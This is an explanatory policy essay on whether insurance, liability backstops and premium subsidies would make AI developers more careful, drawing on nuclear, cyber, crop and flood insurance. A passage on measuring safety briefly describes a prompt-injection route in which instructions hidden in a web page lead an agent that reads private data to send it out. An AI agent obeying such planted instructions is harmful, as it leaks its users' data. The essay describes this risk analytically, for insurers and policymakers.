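The government originally provided more of the cover itself, for a fee based on each plant's maximum power output. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that an operator could reduce this fee only by building a less powerful plant, not by improving training or maintenance. Congress later phased out most of this government cover and made the operators share the losses instead.

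### Shared payments and peer pressure

Suppose an accident causes $10.5 billion of damage to the public. Private insurance pays $500 million, and the operators pay the other $10 billion, or about $106 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe more than $2 billion for an accident at someone else's plant, so it has a strong reason to care how safely its competitors run their plants.

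Even the operator that caused the accident owes only $106 million for its reactor, about 1% of the damage. Sharing the cost gives operators a reason to watch one another but weakens each one's incentive to protect the public.

The operator's larger loss would probably be the plant itself. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to relatively small payments to the public, but it destroyed a nearly new reactor, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. An AI developer may risk less of its own property, because if criminals used its model to attack a power grid, the model would still work afterward.

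After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other companies to evaluate each plant. Insurers also inspect plants. One of them, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is owned by its customers. It covers damage to their plants and considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. This gives operators a financial reason to act on their peers' criticism, and a bad rating can also embarrass executives in front of their competitors.

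Trout and colleagues consider the mutual insurer critical to the industry's effective self-regulation. American nuclear plants became more reliable after 1979, but federal regulators also tightened their rules and operators gained experience, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from insurance or peer review.

### The size of the nuclear subsidy

The cap on liability is a subsidy because operators do not pay to insure against damage above it. Estimates of its value vary widely, from more than $20 million per reactor per year in an early study to about $2.3 million in a 1998 study by the economists Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes and about $600,000 in a 2008 estimate by the Congressional Budget Office. The estimates depend on the chance of accidents much worse than any the country has had.

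Critics object that a company with limited liability will spend too little on safety. The size of the subsidy limits how strong this effect can be. If expected damage above the cap is $600,000 a year, an operator without a cap would save at most $600,000 a year by preventing all of it, so the cap removes little of the incentive to be careful. The cap could remove much more of that incentive if the estimate of more than $20 million is right.

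The cap on nuclear liability probably affected how many plants companies built more than how carefully they ran them, since they might not have built the plants without it. An AI backstop could likewise lead developers to release products they would otherwise have considered too risky, even if they tested each one just as carefully.

### Layered backstops for AI

Several American proposals would adapt the layered structure of nuclear insurance to AI. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, suggests compulsory private insurance, then a shared industry pool, then federal reinsurance. Trout and colleagues propose a similar structure but do not set amounts for its layers. They expect catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without overwhelming them, and think only governments could cover much larger ones.

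In return for the backstop, the government could require developers to improve security, be more transparent or make payments. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. These measures could make developers more careful even if the backstop itself weakened their incentives. AIUC would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, a conflict of interest that Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

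Allen's report for CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a backstop in stages, and compares it to Price-Anderson in one place and to the terrorism program in another. The difference matters to developers because under the nuclear model they would all owe a large payment after one developer's accident, whereas under the terrorism model the government would recover its money from policyholders in general, most of whom have no influence over how anyone builds AI.

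Congress may not create a backstop for AI until after a disaster. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that a backstop like the terrorism program could cover the largest losses but has the weakest political prospects, because no AI failure has yet forced the government and insurers to agree on one. Meanwhile, the government could at least improve the available information. It already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to do the same for severe AI scenarios.

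### A government indemnity priced by risk

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes that the government cover developers directly for disasters too large to insure. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. For example, if experts thought a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. Safety work that halved the risk would save the developer $50 million.

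The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will say. It pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the group to choose "1 in 1,000" but 25% do, those who chose it earn a bonus. In theory, honesty is the best strategy if most others are honest. Developers would still want to understate their risks, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

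Trout recommends that the fee depend on the computing power used in training. A fee based only on computing power would have the same flaw as the old nuclear fee, because a developer could reduce it only by training a smaller model. Trout also mentions individual fees, but these would reward care only if the experts knew enough about each developer's precautions.

The fees would help pay for safety research. The government would match developers' contributions under a formula that favors projects with many supporters. Under the standard version of the formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government, whereas the government would add nothing to $4 million from a single developer.

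Trout accepts that no government could compensate anyone for human extinction. The fee for that risk would work as a tax on danger rather than as insurance.

### A mutual insurer owned by developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, AIUC's Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose that the leading developers form a mutual insurer to cover one another. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared research. Trout (2025) argues that developers are unlikely to set up such an insurer unless the law requires them to buy catastrophe cover. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, since it would then be insuring itself.

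How much a developer could lose varies widely between the designs. Suppose there are five equal developers, and one causes a $50 billion accident. Private insurance, where there is any, covers the first $1 billion, and the five developers split the next $20 billion equally through an industry pool or mutual. The table leaves out deductibles and later surcharges.

| Design | Developer at fault pays after the accident | Government pays |
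|---|---|---|
| Private insurance, industry pool, government layer | $4 billion | $29 billion |
| Private insurance, free government layer | Nothing | $49 billion |
| Government indemnity priced by risk | Nothing, but it paid a fee in advance | $50 billion |
| Private insurance, developers' mutual, no government layer | $4 billion, plus up to $29 billion from its own assets | Nothing |

With an industry pool, the developer at fault pays 8% of the damage, compared with about 1% in the nuclear example, because fewer companies share the cost. Its four competitors also pay $4 billion each, so they have a reason to object if it releases a dangerous model. But once the damage exceeds $21 billion, none of them pays more for a worse accident unless the government charges for its layer according to risk.

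A rich developer has the most to lose under the mutual without a government layer. If the developer could not pay all of the remaining $29 billion, its victims would bear the shortfall. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make other AI firms pay what a bankrupt firm could not. This would compensate more victims and give firms more reason to monitor one another, although a firm close to bankruptcy would still have little to lose.

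## Whether the effect would reach the companies that build AI models

Most businesses that want AI insurance are deployers, such as banks and hospitals, that use models from a few developers. A premium subsidy meant to increase AI use would therefore go mainly to deployers, although developers make many of the decisions that determine how often a model fails. The subsidy would rarely change what a developer owes after an accident, but it could change how much customers will pay for a safer model.

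### One loss from start to finish

Suppose a mortgage lender builds a developer's model into its application system, as OpenAI allows its business customers to do. An update makes the model reject thousands of qualified applicants. They sue, and the lender has to pay them $10 million. The lender's insurance policy has a $500,000 deductible, so the insurer pays $9.5 million.

The insurer can then try to recover its money from whoever was at fault, a right called subrogation. But it takes over only its customer's rights, so any limit in the lender's contract with the developer also binds the insurer. These limits are low. OpenAI's terms cap a customer's recovery at the amount it paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is more, according to ConductAtlas, a website that analyzes companies' terms. Anthropic's commercial terms, also quoted by ConductAtlas, limit each side's liability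 to the last 12 months' fees, with some exceptions. They also rule out claims for lost profits, revenue or data.

If the lender paid $200,000 in fees over the past year, the developer owes it at most $200,000. The table assumes that the developer was entirely at fault and that, under a cap, the insurer keeps whatever it recovers.

| Lender's insurance | Contract with the developer | Lender pays | Insurer pays | Developer pays |
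|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No cap | $0 | $0 | $10 million |
| None | Capped at 12 months' fees | $9.8 million | $0 | $200,000 |
| $500,000 deductible | No cap | $0 | $0 | $10 million |
| $500,000 deductible | Capped at 12 months' fees | $500,000 | $9.3 million | $200,000 |

The cap greatly reduces what the developer owes, and the lender's insurance doesn't change that amount. In practice, insurance might slightly increase what developers pay, because an insurer has lawyers and may sue where a small business would give up. With a cap this low, though, the lawsuit could cost more than it recovered.

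The rejected applicants never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't bind them and they could sue the developer directly, but winning would be difficult. Many legal scholars have concluded that AI decisions are too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect in most cases, according to The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*.

Copyright is different because developers have promised to protect their business customers. Since January 2024, Anthropic has agreed to defend these customers against claims that their authorized use of its models infringed copyright, as Mollod reports in *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. In its *Service Terms*, OpenAI also promises to cover certain claims over what its models produce for enterprise customers. For these claims, the developer in effect already insures the deployer, so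 subsidizing the deployer's own policy would change little.

### What customers will pay for a safer model

When contracts protect a developer from paying for most of its customers' losses, its main financial reason to prevent those losses is that customers may pay more for a safer model or switch to a competitor's. Suppose the developer has 1,000 business customers, and each can expect to lose $300,000 a year from the model's mistakes. For $60 million a year, the developer could cut each customer's expected loss to $100,000.

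| Customers' insurance | Most each would pay for the safer model | Total from 1,000 customers | Is the work worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, able to pay their losses | $200,000 | $200 million | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | $0 | No |
| Full cover, risk-based premium | $200,000 | $200 million | Yes |
| Full cover, risk-based premium, government pays 80% | $40,000 | $40 million | No |
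| Full cover, risk-based premium, government pays $80,000 | $200,000 | $200 million | Yes |

The proportional subsidy can therefore make a developer less careful even though the developer receives none of the money. In this example, the safety work stops being worthwhile once the subsidy reaches 70%. A small program would weaken the developer's incentive much less. If only 100 of the customers received the 80% subsidy, the other 900 would still pay up to $180 million for the safer model.

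The subsidy makes no difference if customers weren't already choosing models for their safety. For example, a startup with too few assets to pay a large judgment has little reason to pay for protection against one. A large hospital might be willing to pay for a safer model but have no way to tell which one makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

Many businesses already pay a flat premium for AI risks through ordinary policies that cover those risks without mentioning them. This "silent cover" accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI, according to a report cited in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. If these businesses moved to a risk-based policy with an 80% subsidy, the most they would pay extra for the safer model would rise from nothing to $40,000. Customers who had been paying for their own losses would have less incentive to choose the safer model under the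 same subsidy.

Insurers could also lead developers to build safer models by refusing to cover unsafe ones or charging more for them. Car insurance is an encouraging precedent. Drivers buy it, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers founded in 1959, has for decades influenced how manufacturers design cars through its crash-test ratings. Trout argues that a few insurers can agree to pay for safety research far more easily than millions of drivers can, and that insurers' ratings are more credible than a manufacturer's. But Trout also calls this kind of cooperation among insurers the exception.

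Some insurers have begun to examine their customers' AI. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself, and that Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they manage AI. Subsidized premiums could bring such insurers more customers, which would give developers more reason to meet the insurers' standards. But three companies supply the models for most deployments, so an insurer that refused to cover one company's models would lose much of its potential market.

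### How much developers owe now

So far, AI lawsuits have mainly affected developers. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that only use AI barely appear. This may change as these businesses give AI more important work, but for now a subsidy for deployers would mostly cover losses that don't yet appear in the data.

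Developers have much less insurance than they might need. OpenAI's reported cover of about $300 million would pay at most 15% of a $2 billion judgment. Subsidizing that policy would therefore do little to weaken OpenAI's incentive to prevent its largest losses, unless the subsidy also led it to buy much more cover. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, says in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) that some developers have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money. Self-insurance leaves the loss with the company, so it preserves the incentive to be careful.

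Larger companies often insure themselves through a subsidiary called a captive. Trout gives Google and Microsoft as examples. If the government paid a share of the premium, the parent company would receive public money for moving its own funds to its captive. It could also increase the subsidy by having the captive charge a higher premium.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows how quickly a penalty can shrink relative to a growing company's revenue. When Anthropic agreed to pay it in 2025, the settlement was slightly more than the company's third-quarter revenue of $1.4 billion. A year later, quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), so the settlement equaled about eight days of revenue. Wolff notes that it is also unclear exactly how much of the settlement Anthropic will pay directly.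 The lawsuit concerned how Anthropic gathered its training data, so it gave developers little reason to make their models less dangerous.

Lawsuits over injuries are more directly about safety. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI over the product's design. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its driving software and awarded more than $240 million. If victims often win such cases, developers will have a strong reason to prevent injuries, whatever insurance their business customers buy.

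The Trump administration has sent mixed signals about liability. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks favored relying on existing liability law instead of new safety rules, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. The president's AI task force warned developers that they must report security incidents and remedy the harm. But courts have few precedents for deciding how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and whoever uses the model.

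A month later, the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least 12 months, so that companies would be more willing to report them (Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). This would reduce one penalty for carelessness, but victims could still sue. If the government shared what it learned, insurers would gain some of the data they need to price AI risks.

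The European Commission also withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

Weak liability limits both the harm and the good that insurance can do. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't make AI companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law holds them liable for it. A company that owes nothing after an accident has no liability to insure, so even with a subsidy, an insurer would have no reason to inspect it. If courts or Congress made developers clearly liable, subsidizing their insurance would have a much larger effect, whether good or bad.

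### Are developers already too careless?

Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, set out a framework in December 2025 in which insurance can improve safety where companies are already too careless because they couldn't pay the damages they might owe, are racing rivals, are overconfident or expect a bailout. The result also depends on whether insurers do enough to offset both those pressures and the moral hazard that insurance adds.

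Trout tested whether developers were judgment-proof by asking if they could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that private insurers might cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many startups probably could not, and Trout was uncertain about OpenAI and Anthropic because they might have been able to raise the money from investors.

When Trout wrote, investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. In November 2026, the company priced its first public share sale at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. The sale could raise about $68.5 billion, more than three times the damages in Trout's test. But Anthropic has made nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, and a disaster could cause its share price to collapse just when it needed to raise money. Even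 so, it now looks much less judgment-proof for a $20 billion accident, though not for a $1 trillion one.

This weakens the case for subsidizing the richest developers' insurance. Subsidized cover would take away part of their existing reason to be careful and replace it with the hope that an insurer will notice their safety efforts. The case is stronger for small developers, which have less to lose.

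The evidence of a race is stronger. Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said safety research should receive more priority. A startup may also worry more about falling behind this year than about a catastrophe that might never happen. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's comments. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic responded by pointing to its testing and its policy on when to slow development.

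Insurance doesn't automatically slow a race between developers. Trout acknowledges that if an insurer did no more than charge each developer a premium equal to its expected losses, a developer able to pay those losses would face the same choice between safety and speed as before. The insurer would also have to do something like fund safety research or refuse to cover companies that fell below a minimum standard. It might be willing to, because it doesn't care which of its customers wins and could keep more of the benefit of safety research than a single developer, whose competitors can use the results for free. A premium subsidy does not by itself pay for these safety measures.

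Overconfidence is harder to measure. Trout argues that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. But developers can hardly claim to be unaware of the danger. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, mainly because of future superintelligence. A company can describe a risk accurately and still believe that it is better than its rivals at controlling it. Such a company would also see little need for insurance, even if it were subsidized, which is one reason Trout favors making catastrophe cover compulsory.

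The evidence that developers expect a bailout is the weakest. Governments would have good reason to rescue an industry they consider vital to the economy and national security, and Trout thinks American politicians increasingly see AI this way. But Trout found little sign that the government had let the companies responsible for the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill avoid the costs. A disaster might also turn the public against AI and lead to strict regulation instead of a rescue. An explicit federal backstop would make help more certain, so it could create some of the carelessness that Trout wants insurance to correct.

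Trout also distinguishes harm to a developer's customers from harm to everyone else. A bank can stop paying for a model that keeps giving its staff wrong answers, but if criminals use the model to shut down a power grid, most of the victims have no contract to cancel. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, and much less with ordinary product failures.

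A subsidy for deployers would mostly support the wrong kind of policy. It would help thousands of businesses insure against relatively small failures, but insurers generally put more effort into preventing losses at a few large companies than at many small ones. Trout considers it worse to require many companies to buy limited cover than to require a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover. A subsidy for ordinary business policies would also spread limited cover across many companies, though none would have to buy it.

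### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance shows that insurance can fail to improve security even without a subsidy. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would discover which security measures worked and reward companies for adopting them, as fire insurers had encouraged sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, conclude that the market grew but did little to make computer systems more secure.

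Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it required multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A proper inspection needed expensive technical experts, and insurers competing for customers in a growing market had little reason to pay for them. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a retailer that improved its security would pay the same premium.

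Insurers also lacked good data, because companies didn't report many attacks and hackers kept changing their methods. A sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who raised premiums sharply. Some insurers avoided collecting detailed information about attacks because a customer's opponents might use it in court. Trout, who is more optimistic about insurance, agrees that lawyers provided by insurers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. This reduced the risk of a lawsuit but made it harder to prevent further attacks.

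Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to follow the same pattern because models change quickly, companies have reason to hide failures, and even developers disagree about how to make AI safe. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports instead of relying on insurers.

Their evidence shows that insurers did a poor job of rewarding security, but not that insurance made companies less secure. Showing that would require comparing insured companies with similar uninsured ones.

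Allen blames missing institutions more than insurance itself. The CSIS report argues that the cyber market never developed a reliable way to verify what customers told their insurers. To avoid a repeat, Allen proposes auditors and an incident database, which he would model partly on an aviation safety reporting system. Schwarcz and Wolff also want better incident data. They differ from Allen mainly in doubting that insurers would use it to make AI safer.

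More recent developments in cyber insurance give Allen's side some support. Trout reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and have agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. In May 2026, Wolff wrote that cyber insurers had become better at recommending safeguards as they gained more data. But regulators had also become more active after an attack on a major US oil pipeline, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from insurance.

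AI may be easier to inspect than a nuclear plant in one respect, because an insurer can cheaply test a model by trying to make it misbehave but can't safely cause a nuclear accident as a test. However, an insurer that covers only a deployer may not have access to the developer's training methods, internal tests or records of past failures. It might learn that a lender's chatbot gives bad advice without finding out whether the lender or the developer could have prevented it.

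If AI insurers price their policies as most cyber insurers did, premiums won't depend on safety even without a subsidy. But a subsidy would lead more businesses to buy cover that gives them little reason to choose a safe model. The cyber record therefore suggests that subsidizing AI insurance now, while insurers know little about the risks, would be worse than subsidizing it once they can tell safe models from unsafe ones.

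### Reasons for safety that insurance leaves in place

Even a deployer with full insurance wants a model that works. If a lender's model fails, its insurance may compensate the rejected applicants, but the lender could still lose business while it fixes the system. Unreliable models have slowed the use of AI in important financial work, so a developer that solved the problem would gain customers. The demand for reliable models gives developers a strong reason to prevent frequent mistakes, but a much weaker reason to prevent a rare catastrophe, because customers may use a model for years without noticing that it is dangerous.

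A developer's reputation matters too, and one company's accident can damage the whole industry. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators realized that the public would judge them together, which helped persuade them to inspect one another's plants. But concern for reputation can encourage secrecy. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and when damaging information about both companies began to emerge, Trout writes, other plant owners pressed them to settle. An AI developer might similarly protect its reputation by hiding a failure that would have helped its competitors avoid the same mistake.

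Regulators can require safety work whether or not a company has insurance. California's 2025 law on advanced AI makes large developers report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. The law caps penalties at $1 million, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). At its recent pace, Anthropic earns that much revenue in about eight minutes. Losing customers after a public violation would probably cost it far more. In fall 2026, leading developers also signed an agreement with President Trump endorsing outside audits and precautions against cyberattacks, biological weapons and unintended behavior by AI models. The agreement is nonbinding, but the Federal Trade Commission threatened legal action over AI product safety a few days later.

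Employees may care about safety for non-financial reasons. Anthropic lost a researcher when Coxon resigned, and the resignation drew public attention to the company's conduct shortly before its share sale. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so even a few departures can hurt a developer. But staff who leave over safety can no longer argue for it inside the company, and those who stay may be more comfortable with the risks.

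A company's legal structure can also protect safety from financial pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board, so cheaper insurance gives these trustees no personal reason to accept more risk. It does give shareholders a reason to favor more risk, and Anthropic gains many more shareholders by selling shares to the public.

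## Testing designs for an AI premium subsidy

The older programs protected different people, left them with different shares of the loss and checked on them in different ways.

| Program | Who is insured | Public support | Deductible or similar share | Pricing | Inspection | Effect on care | Effect on activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crop insurance | Farmers | Usually 41% to 80% of the premium | 15% to 50% of the expected crop | Adjusted for each farm's harvests | Adjusters and spot checks | Small for fertilizer and pesticide, perhaps larger for failing crops | Slightly more planting |
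| US flood insurance | Owners of homes and other buildings | Prices below expected losses, now rising | Chosen by the owner | Crude until 2021, now based on each property | Building rules enforced by communities | Unclear | Less building where prices rose |
| China's first-set equipment | Makers of new machines | Up to 80% of the premium, with a ceiling | Negotiated (10% of large losses in the pilot) | Negotiated | Tests before approval, then checks by insurers | Unknown | More sales in individual cases |
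| US terrorism backstop | Insurers of businesses | Free reinsurance | 20% of the insurer's premiums, then 20% of further losses | No charge in advance | Left to insurers | Insurers may spread their risks less widely | Unknown |
| US nuclear liability | Plant operators | Legal cap on liability | About $158 million per reactor after any operator's large accident | Partly based on safety ratings | Regulators, insurers and other operators | Plants became more reliable, for several possible reasons | Probably more plants |

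Care improved most clearly at Michigan's gas stations, where fewer tanks leaked after private insurance replaced the flat-priced state fund. But no program changed its deductible, pricing or inspections without changing something else too, so we can't tell from history how much each contributes. We can at least calculate which of them could keep an AI company careful.

The firm in the earlier examples has a 2% chance each year of losing $100 million. It can halve that chance by spending $400,000 a year on safety work.

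### A large enough deductible

Suppose the government pays 80% of a risk-based premium, and the policy has a deductible of D million dollars. The safety work makes the firm one percentage point less likely to pay the deductible, which saves it 0.01 × D. The work also cuts the premium by 0.01 × (100 − D), and the firm keeps a fifth of that. In millions of dollars, the firm does the work if

0.01D + 0.002(100 − D) ≥ 0.4

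This requires a deductible of at least $25 million. A rich developer could pay that, but an accident would bankrupt a firm with $10 million in assets and leave the insurer or the victims to cover the remaining $15 million of the deductible.

A $25 million deductible gives the small firm even less incentive to do the work than a $10 million one. The work would save the firm $250,000 a year with the larger deductible, compared with $280,000 with the smaller. Raising the deductible above $10 million lowers the premium, and so reduces how much the work saves on the premium, but it doesn't increase the amount the firm can lose.

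### Refusing to pay careless firms

An insurer could instead promise to pay only if the firm has done the safety work. Suppose the firm has full cover at a flat premium, so neither the price nor a deductible rewards care. If it skips the work, it has a 2% chance of a $100 million accident. If the insurer would refuse the resulting claim with probability p, a firm able to pay for the accident itself expects to lose 0.02 × p × $100 million by skipping the work. That exceeds the cost of the work once the insurer refuses more than one in five such claims.

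Mistakes raise this threshold. If the insurer also wrongly refused 10% of claims from careful firms, it would have to catch 25% of careless firms. Firms might also stop buying a policy they couldn't rely on.

Even if the insurer were certain to refuse its claim, the firm with $10 million would expect to save money by skipping the work, because its expected loss would be 2% of $10 million, or $200,000 a year, which is half the cost of the work. Its victims would also go uncompensated for $90 million of their losses. The law could make the insurer pay the victims first and then recover what it can from the firm. That would protect the victims, but the firm still couldn't lose more than the $10 million it owns.

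### How large a discount would be enough?

A lower premium rewards a firm before any accident, so it can influence even a firm that an accident would bankrupt. The safety work halves the firm's expected losses, so a perfectly informed insurer would halve the premium. The next table shows the smallest discount that would make the work worthwhile.

| Subsidy | Full cover | $5 million deductible | $10 million deductible |
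|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a fixed sum | 20% | 18% | 17% |
| 50% of the premium | 40% | 37% | 33% |
| 80% of the premium | 100% | 92% | 83% |

With a fixed-sum subsidy, a firm can still have enough reason to do safety work when the insurer's discount reflects less than half of the work's benefit. If the subsidy instead covers 80% of the premium, even the correct discount of 50% is too small to give the firm enough reason.

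Insurers have given discounts about as large as a fixed-sum subsidy needs. Trout and colleagues report that the best-protected customers get up to 25% off cyber insurance, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineers' safety reports. These are upper limits, though, and most cyber insurers set prices mainly by a customer's revenue and industry.

### Measuring how safe an AI system is

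AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is the most developed attempt to give insurers something to measure. It applies to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. Trout and colleagues compare it with three other AI standards and find that only AIUC-1 requires a system to reach set scores in tests. They liken the difference to asking how quickly a car stops instead of whether it has brakes. Every quarter, evaluators repeat the tests and AIUC revises the standard. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is partly AIUC's judgment of its own standard.

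The certificate can still be out of date. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that it reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. A government that checked only the certificate could keep subsidizing an agent after a later test found a serious fault.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers turn test results into a price by multiplying how often a system fails, how much a failure costs and how much the customer uses the system. Suppose a bank's agent handles a million conversations a year, and tests suggest it gives harmful advice in one in 100,000. If each failure costs $20,000, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. A filter that stopped half of these failures would cut the expected loss to $100,000. The insurer would then adjust the price for the system's design, the industry and the chance that many customers fail together.

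There is some evidence that safeguards make a measurable difference. Trout and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The results varied widely, although the models were about equally capable and recent.

Munich Re already prices some AI insurance this way. For its aiSure policies, it examines how the customer builds and updates a model, then uses the model's past performance to estimate how often it will fall short. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the model's quality and stability determine the premium. The Royal Gazette reports that a newer product from Mosaic Insurance and Munich Re pays the customer up to €15 million if a model misses an accuracy target agreed in advance.

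Performance insurance can also reduce testing by the people who buy AI. Munich Re advertises its cover as a way to shorten proofs of concept (POCs), the trials customers run before full use, asking "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" Shorter trials do no harm if Munich Re's own evaluation is at least as good as the testing it replaces. But a trial in a particular hospital, for example, might reveal a problem that didn't show up in the model's past performance elsewhere.

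Tests measure frequent mistakes much better than rare disasters. If a model misreads 2% of invoices and a safer version misreads 1%, a test on 10,000 invoices would find about 200 errors from the first and 100 from the second. But an insurer would expect the $100 million accident only twice a year among 100 careless firms and once a year among 100 careful ones. By chance alone, the careless group would have no more accidents than the careful group in about two years out of five.

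An insurer therefore has to judge the risk of disaster indirectly, by looking for conditions that make one possible. Both *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* and the report by Trout and colleagues identify a dangerous combination of three abilities in an agent: reading private data, receiving material from untrusted sources and sending information out. A criminal can hide instructions in a web page that get the agent to send out the private data. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* argues that companies should fix this problem before insurers cover it. An insurer can check whether an agent has all three abilities before a theft occurs.

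### Why AI is harder to insure than crops, floods or machines

AI changes much faster than the risks that flood and crop insurers cover. A house's height above a river changes little from year to year, and an insurer can base a farm's policy on ten years of harvests. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that coding agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, the agents could handle tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at the start.

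Past losses can then mislead an insurer in either direction. AIUC estimates that between 2023 and 2025, reported AI incidents grew by about 100% a year while use grew by about 350%, so incidents per use fell by roughly 80%. An insurer relying on the 2023 rate would have expected about five times as many incidents in 2025 as were reported. The data are noisy, and AIUC draws no strong conclusion from them. The worst incidents have also become more serious, so the insurer might have underestimated the cost of each one.

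Insurers could respond by reassessing a company during the policy. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests doing so when a developer starts training a new frontier model, releases a model for anyone to download, or finds abilities beyond those the insurer assessed. The existing policy would still cover smaller updates. Developers would have to report these changes honestly, and a series of small updates might add up to a large one without triggering a reassessment.

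Sometimes insurers can't examine a model at all. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that when developers limit access to their most powerful models, insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Restricting access to keep a dangerous model from criminals may therefore also prevent insurers from rewarding the developer's safeguards with lower premiums.

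A faulty AI model can also cause losses for many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. If their failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If every customer uses the same model and all of them fail together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. Droughts and floods also hit many policyholders at once, but usually within one region, while a faulty model can fail in Kansas and Germany on the same day.

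For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model and cover only mistakes in how customers use it. That would give a large bank a strong reason to choose a reliable model, since the bank would pay when the model failed. A small business might be unable to pay, and subsidizing its insurance wouldn't help the victims, because the policy wouldn't cover the model's failure.

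### Who checks the safety work?

One answer is to use the licensed independent auditors, or verifiers, that CSIS recommends. Connecticut's pilot will license up to five, and companies whose systems pass will be able to use the result as evidence in court. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

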